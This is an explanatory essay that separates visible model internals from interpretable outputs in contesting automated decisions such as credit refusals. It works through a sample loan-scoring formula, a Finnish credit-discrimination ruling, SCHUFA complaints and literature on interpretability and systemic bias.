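# Visible Model Internals, Interpretable Outputs and the Contesting of Automated Decisions

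## How an automated decision is made and on what grounds it can be challenged

An automated decision is one that an organisation makes about a person by running recorded facts about them through a computer model. Banks decide loan applications this way, employers use models to choose whom to interview, and some schools use them to detect cheating in exams. The person is called the decision subject, and the organisation is called the deployer. The deployer may have built the model itself or bought it from a developer. The model can be a sum short enough to do by hand or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers.

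People usually demand transparency when an automated decision goes against someone, but the word covers two different properties. A model has visible internals if someone can inspect its form, parameters and computations, whether or not anyone can make sense of them. It has an interpretable output if the person who receives the result can understand it in context, including what it means for them and what it is based on. A model can have either property without the other. An engineer may be able to print every number in a neural network and still have nothing useful to tell a rejected applicant. A lender can also write her a clear letter about a model that no outsider has seen. How much each property helps her depends on what went wrong, and errors can occur at every step between her application and the refusal.

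### From a file to a refusal

A lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe how the deployer, here the lender, instead measures things that tend to go along with repayment and predicts from those. The applicant supplies some of the data, such as her age and the sum she wants to borrow. The lender already has her transaction history and may also search public records and court judgments. From these data the developer picks the features, the measured quantities that serve as the model's inputs. The model turns the features into a score or an estimated probability of repayment, using a rule that the developer has usually fitted to the histories of past borrowers. The deployer compares the result with a threshold it has chosen and grants or refuses the loan.

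Take a lender that scores its applicants like this:

score = 50 + 2 × (years in current job) + 0.5 × (monthly income in euros ÷ 100) − 15 × (missed payments) − 10 (if the postcode has many defaults)

The lender grants loans at 70 points or more. Ana has 4 years in her job, earns 3,000 euros a month, has never missed a payment and lives in a postcode on the lender's list. Her score is 50 + 8 + 15 − 0 − 10 = 63, so the lender refuses her. Without the postcode deduction she would score 73 and get the loan.

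Real scores can look much like this one. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that holds data on about 68 million people, has a new score with twelve criteria. Each criterion is worth a number of points, and the points add up to a total between 100 and 999. Consumers and companies see the same total.

Setting the threshold means choosing which mistakes to accept. If eight in ten people who score 63 would repay, but the lender wants at least nine in ten, it refuses all ten, including the eight who would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues use the philosophical term "inductive risk" for the risk of such mistakes, and they treat its level as an ethical choice that no amount of data can settle.

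They also distinguish two senses in which a decision can be correct, and compare both with the decision a lender actually makes. Write y = 1 if an applicant would repay and y = 0 if not. Let x stand for her true features, p(x) for the true probability that someone with those features repays, and τ for the threshold. A lender with perfect foresight would grant the loan whenever y = 1. A lender with perfect statistics but no foresight would grant it whenever p(x) > τ. Actual lenders have only an estimate of the probability, p̂, and a file that may contain errors, x̃, and they grant the loan whenever p̂(x̃) > τ. So Ana's refusal can be wrong because her file differs from the facts, because the estimate is off for people like her, or because she would have repaid even though the repayment probability for people with her features does not exceed the threshold.

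She will have trouble finding out which. Unless a law or the lender's own policy requires the lender to disclose more, the information about her application is divided roughly as follows.

| Step | Ana's application | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Application form, the lender's records, outside files | The lender; Ana knows what she entered herself |
| Features | 4 years, 3,000 euros, no missed payments, listed postcode | The lender |
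| Model | The formula and its five numbers | The developer, and the lender if it built the model or the seller disclosed it |
| Score | 63 | The lender |
| Threshold | 70 | The lender |
| Decision | Refusal | The lender and Ana |

A regulator starts with none of this but can often demand it, along with other applicants' files. A Finnish case shows how much can depend on that power. In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated area who was trying to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first said it did not have to justify its decision, then pointed to a score from an outside provider. He went to the country's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year. The provider had scored him on his place of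 residence, gender, age and mother tongue. He had no payment defaults on record, and nobody had looked at his income. Separately, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ordered the company to explain the logic of its automated decision-making to a person who had complained about it, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice on the European Data Protection Board's site.

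### Contestation, recourse and justification

Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong or improper in order to have it reviewed or reversed. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call a decision contestable when its subject receives information that can support a demand to have it revoked, which in their usage includes having it reviewed, corrected or rerun. The definition is deliberately narrow and covers a single past decision that a layperson believes is mistaken. It also assumes that the layperson and the decision-maker have opposed interests, since a company may lose trust or face liability if she finds the error. The information has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review but may not be enough to overturn the decision.

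Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. Ana would reach 70 points if her income rose to 4,400 euros a month, if she stayed in her job for another three and a half years, or if she moved. Such advice presupposes that the refusal was sound. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, in which the applicant actually becomes someone who will repay and the decision changes as a result, from contestation, in which she argues that she would have repaid all along.

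The same fact can serve both recourse and contestation. If Ana is told "With a different postcode you would have been approved", she can take it as advice to move house or as grounds for a complaint against the lender. Huang and Grote point out that such overlaps are unusual, because the factors a deployer should not use tend to be ones people cannot easily change, such as race, gender or age. Another drawback of recourse is that people start arranging their lives around the score. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a complaint analysis by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, describes people who feel forced to weigh changing provider against the points they might lose. The federation chose especially striking cases from its members' advice centres, so they show what kinds of trouble occur but cannot be used to estimate how often.

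Justification, in Huang and Grote's sense, concerns whether the model as a whole predicts reliably and whether it is fair and legitimate to use it on everyone who applies. Ordinary applicants cannot work this out themselves, so experts have to test, document and monitor the model, and the burden of proof falls on the developer and the deployer. In contestation, the burden falls on the decision subject, who has to find the error. Whether the model is justified and whether a particular decision is correct are separate questions. The lender may, for example, have excellent repayment figures for its last ten thousand loans and still have the wrong job history in Ana's file.

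Alfrink and colleagues, whom Huang and Grote cite, define "contestability" more broadly, to include protection against illegitimate and unjust decision-making in general. Huang and Grote prefer to separate one person's challenge from the defence of a whole system because the two require different information. That is a good reason for the distinction, but the case of a person who suspects that a model treats her whole group badly falls between the two.

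### Four grounds of challenge

Ana could object to her refusal on four grounds, and each needs its own evidence.

The lender may have wrong data about her. Say she has been in her job for eight years and somebody typed in four. With the entry corrected, she scores 71 and gets the loan. Had the true figure been seven years, she would score 69 and still be refused after the correction. Such errors get in easily. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an employment status that has changed, duplicate entries in a credit history, and court records that belong to someone else of the same name. The applicant seldom sees these errors, because she typically knows only what she entered herself. Huang and Grote discuss a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses over a debt-to-income ratio that it has miscalculated or taken from old figures. Their remedy is to show her the record and ask whether it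 is right. Getting the record changed can be harder. One of the complainants in vzbv's collection wanted SCHUFA to correct how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA asked for an official certificate that he would have to pay for, and did not tell him where its date had come from.

A prediction may be wrong even when the data are right. Ana might have two years' salary in savings, which the formula doesn't include. Another man in the vzbv collection reported more than 300,000 euros in liquid funds, no debts, and a score of 695 out of 999. Huang and Grote give a medical example, in which a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The prediction makes sense for most vegans because their diet tends to be low in iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. This ground is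 hard to argue because the deployer can admit that the model is sometimes wrong and still win. If the model is right about 95 people in 100, Ana has to show that she is probably one of the other five. This is even harder after a loan refusal, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay the loan.

Even if her file is accurate and the prediction is sound, Ana can object to the ten points on the ground that the factor behind them should not count. The Finnish applicant was in this position. He would have met the company's criteria if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. Men in Finland do default more often than women, and the scoring system gave them fewer points for that reason. In decision 216/2017, dated 21 March 2018, the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal nevertheless found discrimination, barred Svea Ekonomi from continuing the practice and backed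 the ban with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. The company replied that no outside body should be able to define its credit criteria. A challenge on this ground therefore depends on a rule about which factors are admissible, and statistical accuracy is not enough to justify using a factor. Gender is often covered by a statute. A postcode is less clear-cut, because the usual objection is that it works as a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. One German complainant asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" There may well be a statistical link, but that does not settle whether a lender may use it.

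Finally, the deduction may disadvantage a whole group. If most people in the listed postcodes belong to one ethnic minority, it falls mainly on that minority, even if the lender calculates every score correctly. Ana's result alone cannot establish this. Huang and Grote point out that showing one person would have succeeded as a member of another group does not prove discrimination against the group as a whole, and that a model with similar results across groups may still discriminate against an individual. A remedy for Ana may not help the group either, because the lender could waive the ten points for her, close her case and go on deducting them from all her neighbours.

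### Systemic bias

Such a pattern is systemic bias if it comes from the rules, data or institutions behind many decisions rather than from an error in a single decision. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022, US National Institute of Standards and Technology Special Publication 1270) sorts bias in AI into systemic, statistical and human categories.

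Systemic bias, on their account, results from institutional procedures and practices that favour some social groups and disadvantage others. It can arise without conscious prejudice, simply because the majority follows existing rules or norms. In the loan example, banks might have lent little in Ana's district for decades. Residents would then have relied on more expensive credit and defaulted more often, and those defaults would have put the district on the list.

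Statistical bias comes from systematic error, typically because the sample does not represent the population. A developer who used civil servants' records to decide how much a year in the same job should count would consistently misjudge seasonal workers in the same direction.

Human bias comes from mental shortcuts that people often take without noticing. For example, a loan officer may trust a score of 63 on the screen over the bank statements on the desk.

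Engineers mostly use the word "bias" to mean systematic inaccuracy, and the postcode deduction may not be biased in that sense. If people in the listed districts really do default more often, removing the deduction could make the model less accurate. The complaint about systemic bias still stands, because it concerns where the difference in defaults came from and who is disadvantaged by it now. Schwartz and colleagues locate part of the problem in what they call the pre-design stage, when a few people decide what the system is for and which data it will use. Someone decided to include postcodes at that stage, long before Ana applied.

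Criteria that look harmless individually can also produce patterns like this. A 22-year-old in the vzbv collection complained that the score treats the ordinary facts of being young as risks. A short time at one address, short contracts and little credit history each lower the score, and young people tend to have all three. Ana's lender does the same on a smaller scale by awarding two points for each year in the job.

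### What Ana would need to see

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes a loan applicant whose lender refuses her, citing "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She understands the refusal but cannot check the entries behind it, test whether a change would alter the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had reached an outcome. Claimants who had obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those who had obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. The gap surely overstates the effect of access. Stewart attributes it to selection effects, but the coding also contributes. In borderline cases, claimants counted as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and claimants who can do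 that already have a good part of a winning case.

What Ana needs to see depends on the ground for her challenge. For wrong data, she needs the entries in her file and enough of the formula to tell whether a correction would lift her score over 70. For the postcode, she needs the size of the deduction, or a single rerun of the model without it. A wrong prediction is harder to challenge because the facts that would help her are ones the lender never requested, so she has to learn what the score leaves out before she knows what to bring. For a pattern against her group, even her complete file would not be enough. She would need to know who lives in the listed postcodes, who else applied, and whom the lender refused.

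## What it means for a model's internals to be visible

To show Ana the model itself, her lender would have to show her its form (which features go in and how the model combines them), its parameters (the fitted numbers, such as the 2 points for each year in a job), and its computations (what the model did with those numbers in her case). Internals can be visible to only some people, as they are now to the lender's engineers but not to Ana. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) proposes a formal way to map what each role in a system can see, and deliberately leaves aside whether the person in that role could understand the answer.

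How much an inspection achieves depends heavily on the model. This section compares three that a lender might use: Ana's formula, a random forest of 500 decision trees, and an open-weight language model. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about an applicant ("Is her income above 2,600 euros?") that ends in a prediction. The developer grows each tree on a different random sample of past borrowers, and the forest averages the trees' predictions. An open-weight language model is a neural network that has learned from text and whose parameters anyone can download. A lender could give it Ana's whole application and ask for a recommendation.

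### Six tests on three models

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step of a prediction from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns whether anyone can predict how the training procedure will behave, for example that it will always settle on the same solution.

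Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the rules the program uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of a particular run, including its data and hardware. A system can have any one of these without the other two.

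| Test | Ana's formula | Forest of 500 trees | Open-weight language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes, in a minute | One prediction in a day; the whole forest, no | No |
| Decomposability | Yes | Single questions, yes; their joint effect, no | No |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes | Partly, since training involves random draws | No |
| Functional transparency | Yes | No summary is both short and exact | No |
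| Structural transparency | Only with the lender's code | Only with the lender's code | Partly |
| Run transparency | Only with Ana's record | Only with Ana's record | Only with the stored prompt, model version and random settings |

The forest shows why Lipton separates the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. If each tree is twelve questions deep, a prediction for Ana takes 500 × 12 = 6,000 comparisons, which a person could finish in a little over eight hours at five seconds each. But each tree can have up to 2¹² = 4,096 end points, or about two million across the forest, and nobody can hold those in mind together. A person could not work through even one prediction from a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model performs roughly two arithmetic steps per parameter for each word or piece of a word, so at one step a second, the first would take about 500 years.

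Lipton points out that a linear formula with enough terms, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. The meaning of a parameter can also depend on which other variables the model includes. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Ana's 2 points for each year in a job might become 3 if the lender dropped the postcode and fitted the formula again. The 2 points describe how this formula scores her, and she should not read them as a measure of how a year in a job affects repayment.

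Creel's levels reveal problems that even a simple formula leaves hidden. Ana's formula doesn't show what the program does with a blank income field. If a programmer made it count as zero, a blank would lower her score by 15 points, and only someone who knew the code would find out why. Cosmologists found coding errors even in two standard software packages when they ran the same model in both and compared the results. If a clerk typed 4 years instead of 8, the mistake would appear only in the record of Ana's run, not in the formula or the code. Creel also gives the example of risk scores that count a defendant's earlier arrests. Where police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the data will be biased, and inspecting the algorithm or the code will not reveal this.

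A language model's internals are visible in the sense that an engineer with the weights and the input can in principle trace the response of every artificial neuron. The engineer still can't state the rule that the network has learned. Creel also objects to treating a model as transparent because someone can follow it from one input to one output, since that path might be an easy one. The objection is right about models, but Ana is challenging a single decision, so one path may be all she needs.

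### What publication leaves in place

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) traces opacity to three sources. The first is that companies and governments keep models secret, and publishing a model removes only this one. The second is that most people lack the technical training to read models. The third is that machine learning works at a scale and in a way that does not match human reasoning, so even technical training is not enough to understand a model.

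This is enough, or nearly enough, for Ana's formula because she can add and subtract. If the lender published the forest, she would receive a file with up to two million end points in a format made for software. She could hire a data scientist to make up for her lack of training, but the data scientist would still have to deal with the model's size. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) takes up an older distinction from research on government between nominal transparency, where the information is available, and effective transparency, where its audience can use it. *Transparent to whom* (2018) similarly argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Experiments on what lay people gain from seeing a model have had discouraging results.

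Secrecy is the easiest of the three to end, yet even simple systems are kept secret. New York City assigns pupils to schools by priority rules and random numbers, but officials do not disclose the process to parents, citing trade secrets and the fear that parents would game it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) explains such choices by the incentives of the people who make them. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf has different interests and knows more about the work. Here the public is the principal and deployers are its agents. This includes private lenders, because discrimination and consumer protection law gives them duties to the public. A deployer that discloses how its system works may face lawsuits, damage its reputation or help a competitor, while most of the benefit goes to other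 people. Deployers will therefore tend to disclose too little, even when nobody means any harm.

The same incentives affect which model a deployer picks. Cofone and Strandburg argue that designers may choose an opaque system when a transparent one could do the job nearly as well. The deployer can then use the opacity as an excuse to withhold things anybody could understand, such as the system's objective, its inputs and the data behind it. They regard secrecy about those items as more suspicious than a network that is hard to read. Because their argument is about incentives, it cannot establish whether a particular lender chose its random forest for accuracy or for opacity.

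They argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if the criteria are imperfect stand-ins for what the deployer wants to know, people can change the disclosed characteristics, the change is worth the effort and expense, and it raises the score without making the person any more eligible. Ana could raise her score by earning more, but then she would also be better able to repay. Moving to another postcode would add ten points without improving her ability to repay, but few people would move house to get a loan for building materials. The lender could therefore publish most of the formula without much risk.

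### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford dispute the assumption behind calls for transparency that observation produces insight and insight produces control. Either step can fail, even when a capable audience has full disclosure. Google's engineers had complete access to a photo application that labelled Black people as gorillas, but they could not say precisely where the fault lay. An organisation can also answer a request for records by printing all of them, which buries the incriminating page in hundreds of reams. A system that keeps learning will have changed by the time anyone has finished reading it. And when the facts do come out, exposure achieves little against an organisation that can tolerate it. Ananny and Crawford cite the data-broker industry, which has so far withstood demands to open it up.

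They propose examining the people, data and institutional habits that give a model its effect, as well as the model's internals. At Ana's lender, that would mean asking who compiled the list of postcodes, how often anyone revises it, and what a loan officer does when the screen shows 63, none of which is in the formula.

The argument shows that seeing a model's internals is not enough, but it can still be useful. Ananny and Crawford themselves grant that holding a system to account may require access to its code. Creel is more optimistic about partial views, because one form of transparency can be enough for a particular task. Each position is right about a different kind of complaint. If Ana suspects a typing error, she needs the record of her run and doesn't need to know how the lender works as an institution. She needs that wider inquiry if she thinks no lender should deduct points for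 a postcode.

### Reading the inside of a large language model

Interpretability researchers work on the obstacle that publication leaves for experts, the scale of the computation. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations, and a single number in such a list rarely has one meaning. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list x as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

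x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. There may be millions of patterns, but training pushes almost all the strengths to zero for any given text. Researchers then look at which texts make a pattern strong and name the pattern after what those texts share, such as a famous bridge. They call these patterns features, which is confusing because "feature" can also mean an input, such as Ana's income.

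Cofone and Strandburg cite work of this kind, which Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2024, as evidence that data scientists have rigorous ways to interpret opaque models. This gives the work too much credit. OpenAI's *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* reported 16 million features. But when the team ran GPT-4 on the rewritten activations instead of the real ones, it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary evidently left out a good deal of what GPT-4 does.

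Circuit tracing connects features into steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers replaced parts of a model with a more readable stand-in and mapped which features strengthened or weakened which others, one prompt at a time. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the map led from Dallas through Texas to Austin. They then replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence for the map, because it correctly predicted the effect of an intervention. But the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words, far shorter than a loan file, could take hours of human work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported in March 2025 that detectors built on sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler ones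 at recognising harmful requests, and it moved effort to other approaches.

Models built for tables of data have had less attention, although a lender is more likely to use one. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) presents what it calls the first mechanistic analysis of TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables. It found evidence of structured calculation inside the network, but it says that understanding of how such models reach their predictions is generally very limited.

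Reading a model's internals requires access to its weights and activations, as well as computing power and technical training. Outsiders can study open-weight models, but if a model runs behind a company's interface, only the company and the people it gives access to can look inside. Researchers have used internal readings to find and reduce hiring bias in language models, but a rejected applicant has no practical way to do the same.

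### Whether high-stakes decisions need such models at all

A deployer could avoid these difficulties by using a model that is easy to read. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that deployers should do so. Rudin uses "black box" for both models too complicated for anyone to understand and models that a company keeps secret. The argument rests on four premises: that people who make high-stakes decisions need to see how a model works, that a separate explanation cannot replace seeing this, that simple models are often as accurate on structured data, and that commercial interest is no good reason to keep a model secret. Structured data are tables with meaningful columns, like the data in Ana's application.

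The need for visible internals is clearest with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges must do so themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. The tool also uses more than 130 factors. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, and the errors are independent, then 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, of the questionnaires contain at least one mistake. With three factors, it would be 3%. A critic can reply that a list of the inputs would be enough to warn the judge, without a simple model. Lipton, in a passage that Cofone and Strandburg quote, raises a harder objection from medicine, that a transparent model may win doctors' trust now but hold back better care later.

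Rudin argues against separate explanations on the grounds that an explanation that always matched the model could replace it, so any explanation worth producing must be wrong somewhere. How often and how badly it is wrong is an empirical question. Some uses of disclosure don't require a perfect match. Cofone and Strandburg note that disclosing a system's objective and training data allows meaningful scrutiny even when nobody can follow the calculation.

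Rudin's argument depends mostly on the premise that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results, finding faults in the data and starting again than by switching algorithms. A model with three if-then rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. None of the many applications Rudin had worked on in health care, criminal justice and finance had required a black box.

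Readable models have become more flexible than three rules. A generalised additive model has the form

score = f₁(years in job) + f₂(income) + f₃(missed payments) + …

where each f is a curve that the developer fits to the data and anyone can look at on a graph. Ana's formula is the special case in which the curves are straight lines. The Explainable Boosting Machine builds its curves out of small decision trees, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that it competes with random forests and with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees, on standard datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise finds additive models competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones.

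Opaque models have improved as well. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) presents a 53-million-parameter classification network trained entirely on artificial tables. Given a table of past borrowers and a new applicant, it predicts the outcome in one pass. It outperforms every other model on TabArena, a standard benchmark. On tables of up to a million rows, it beats tree-based models that were tuned for eight hours. Prior Labs names credit scoring among the fields that depend on tabular data. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026), from outside the company, describes ensembles of trees as the strongest general-purpose method in large comparisons and reports that TabPFN is the most accurate on small and moderate tables. The top model is opaque in both cases, which makes it harder to claim in general that complexity doesn't improve accuracy.

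The strongest version of TabPFN-3 leads all models from outside its family by more than 200 points on Elo, a rating borrowed from chess. A 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons in four. Elo counts a narrow win as much as a wide one, so it doesn't measure the size of the performance gap, which is what Rudin's premise is about. A fixed benchmark also leaves out the cycle of reading results and repairing data that helped most in New York. But even a small gap can affect many people. For a lender with a million applicants, one percentage point of accuracy is 10,000 decisions. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that the loss from choosing an explainable model varies and may often be small. That supports a presumption in favour of simple models that a deployer can rebut with figures from its own data.

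The choice is also less stark than it was in 2018. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses an opaque model for tables to decide which inputs a readable additive model should combine. The lender would then deploy only the readable one. Rudin already allowed for opaque models during development, to find out what accuracy is possible. The choice is still stark for free text and images. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and argues only that designers can build some readability into such models. A lender that uses a language model to assess a covering letter has no three-rule model readily available to replace it.

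The remaining obstacle is profit, because a company that charges for each prediction has little to sell once three published rules do the job. Rudin thinks only policy can solve this. According to The Next Web's *AI models need to be 'interpretable' rather than just 'explainable'* (2020), she proposes that regulators either forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs the same task, or require anyone who introduces one to report how accurate the readable methods are. A ban would require someone to decide what counts as the same performance, and a deployer could contest that decision for years. The reporting requirement is more modest, but it would show how much accuracy this lender would lose on its own applicants by using a formula that Ana could check, which the leaderboards don't show.

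## What it means for a person to be able to interpret an output

Suppose Ana's lender does publish its formula, and she uses it to calculate the same score the lender did, 63 points. She now knows how her score was produced, but she may still not know whether 63 is just below the cutoff or far below it, whether the lender's concern is with her or with where she lives, or whether she should complain. A friend who works at the bank could tell her most of this in one sentence ("You only just missed it, and it was the postcode") without showing her any arithmetic.

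### Describing a mechanism and grasping a meaning

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats explanation and interpretation as separate kinds of understanding. In the report's terms, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, often so that someone can improve the system. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the reader's own goals and values, so that the reader can decide what to do. When a car's warning light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's software has detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

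The distinction draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of how people remember and use information, particularly numbers. According to the theory, someone who sees a number stores several versions of it at once. The verbatim version is the figure itself, and a gist is a simpler version that keeps what the figure means to that person. The roughest gists only sort things into categories, often "some" and "none", while finer ones put them in order, as "more" and "less". People prefer to decide using the roughest version, and they turn to a more precise one when it doesn't distinguish between their options.

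For Ana, the verbatim version is 63 points out of a required 70, and the gist is that she fell just short. The gist is enough for deciding whether to ask for a review. But if she discovers that the lender has recorded too few years in her job, she needs more than the gist, because nobody can work out from "just short" whether correcting the entry would raise her score to 70.

Fuzzy-trace theory also holds that people form the gist alongside the verbatim version and do not extract it from the details, so more detail need not bring more understanding. Broniatowski gives the example of hypothetical programs that detect malicious accounts on a social network. One is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice would prefer the first. A computer scientist who knows that the two possible answers are equally common would see that 52.4% is hardly better than tossing a coin. The second program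 is more useful, because reversing its answers makes them right 73.3% of the time. An applicant who receives a bare score is in the position of the novice, who has the same numbers as the computer scientist but lacks the background to see what they mean.

Broniatowski's main example is a model that recommends rejecting someone who wants to rent a flat. An explanation would give the coefficients of the logistic regression (a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability) that the developer trained, and show that the applicant's values produce a result below the threshold. An analyst might then notice that the length of her rental history had the largest effect. An interpretation would be that she looks like a risk because she has no rental history. She can understand this without knowing anything about machine learning, as long as she knows why landlords care about rental histories.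 Broniatowski adds that she can also act on it, since the solution is to build up a rental history, not to change the algorithm.

That last step is advice about recourse. The interpretation can also support a challenge if it is false, because an applicant who has rented for ten years will see that something is wrong with her file. But an applicant may accept the facts and object that the landlord gives them too much weight. She then needs to know how much they counted, which Broniatowski's division treats as part of the explanation. Interpretation and explanation are therefore harder to separate for someone contesting a decision than for a driver with a warning light. To interpret her refusal, Ana has to learn what it was based on as well as what it means for her. That requires a few facts about the mechanism, such as which entries and factors made the difference, but not every coefficient.

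Some direct evidence suggests that people experience the two kinds of understanding separately. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes a test of four systems that build machine-learning models automatically. Of the 86 subject experts and data scientists recruited, 43 completed at least one test and a questionnaire. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions people tend to answer alike, put "I can make sense of the results" and "I can explain how the system got them" into different groups, although the two were somewhat correlated. This is weak support for the theory because the sample is small and the questionnaire recorded only whether users felt that they understood.

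The same study found that people who did well on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking reported making more sense of the results. An output can therefore be interpretable to one applicant and not to another, even if both receive the same letter. Whether a model's internals are visible also depends on who is looking, but a lender can control that by granting access, which it can't do with what an applicant already knows.

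### The same words with other meanings

Other authors use these words differently, and sometimes the other way round. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form is simple or constrained enough to be useful to someone, and uses "explainable" for a black box with a second model added to account for it. *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) draws a similar distinction and calls explainable AI "fool's gold". However, *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) uses "model interpretability" for the aim of the after-the-fact explanations that Rudin rejects.

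In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt distinguishes interpretability, which concerns how a model works and how it produced a particular output, from transparency, which concerns how people design, test and govern the system. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli treats interpretability as a property of explanations, not of systems.

Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, come closest to reversing Broniatowski's terms. They call simple linear models fully interpretable because people can readily follow them. They use "explainability" for an account of inputs and outputs that people understand even though the details of the connection are unavailable. They also complain that the EU's AI Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, so the Act doesn't settle what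 the terms mean either.

From here on, an output is interpretable if it allows "interpretation" in Broniatowski's sense and also shows the recipient what it is based on, as Ana's case required. Broniatowski's "explanation" mostly concerns the model's internals.

### Rules too complex to follow and rules that make no sense

An applicant can fail to understand a rule in two ways. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them in practice. They call it nonintuitive when people can follow the rules but cannot find a sensible explanation for why those rules should work.

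Four mathematical properties affect how easy a model is to follow, and Ana's formula has three of them. It is linear, because each further year in her job adds the same two points. It is monotonic, because more income never lowers her score. It has few dimensions, with only four inputs. But it isn't continuous, because moving across the street into a listed postcode lowers her score by ten points at once.

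Monotonicity also matters for the curves in additive models. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) had 57 participants rate the mental effort demanded by 144 plots of such curves. A simple model could predict the ratings from the number of peaks and dips in a curve. A developer who chooses an additive model for its readability can therefore lose some of that benefit if the curves have many peaks and dips.

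As an example of a nonintuitive rule, Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they usually eat for breakfast. The rule would be easy to follow, but nobody could say why it works. Developers value machine learning partly because it finds patterns that people would miss, so it should also produce rules like this. Selbst and Barocas avoid the word "counterintuitive" because people have no intuition about such rules either way.

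Selbst and Barocas doubt that it would help if models relied on causes rather than correlations, as critics often propose. The causes of human behaviour can be as strange as the correlations, and people often object to a correlation only because it doesn't fit a familiar causal story, which may itself be wrong.

Ana can read the postcode deduction in the formula, but the formula doesn't explain why her neighbours' defaults should count against someone who has never missed a payment. The breakfast fruit rule makes people suspicious because they can't readily explain it. For postcodes, an explanation comes to mind at once, that people there are bad with money, and it may stop Ana or a judge from asking whether decades of expensive credit caused the defaults.

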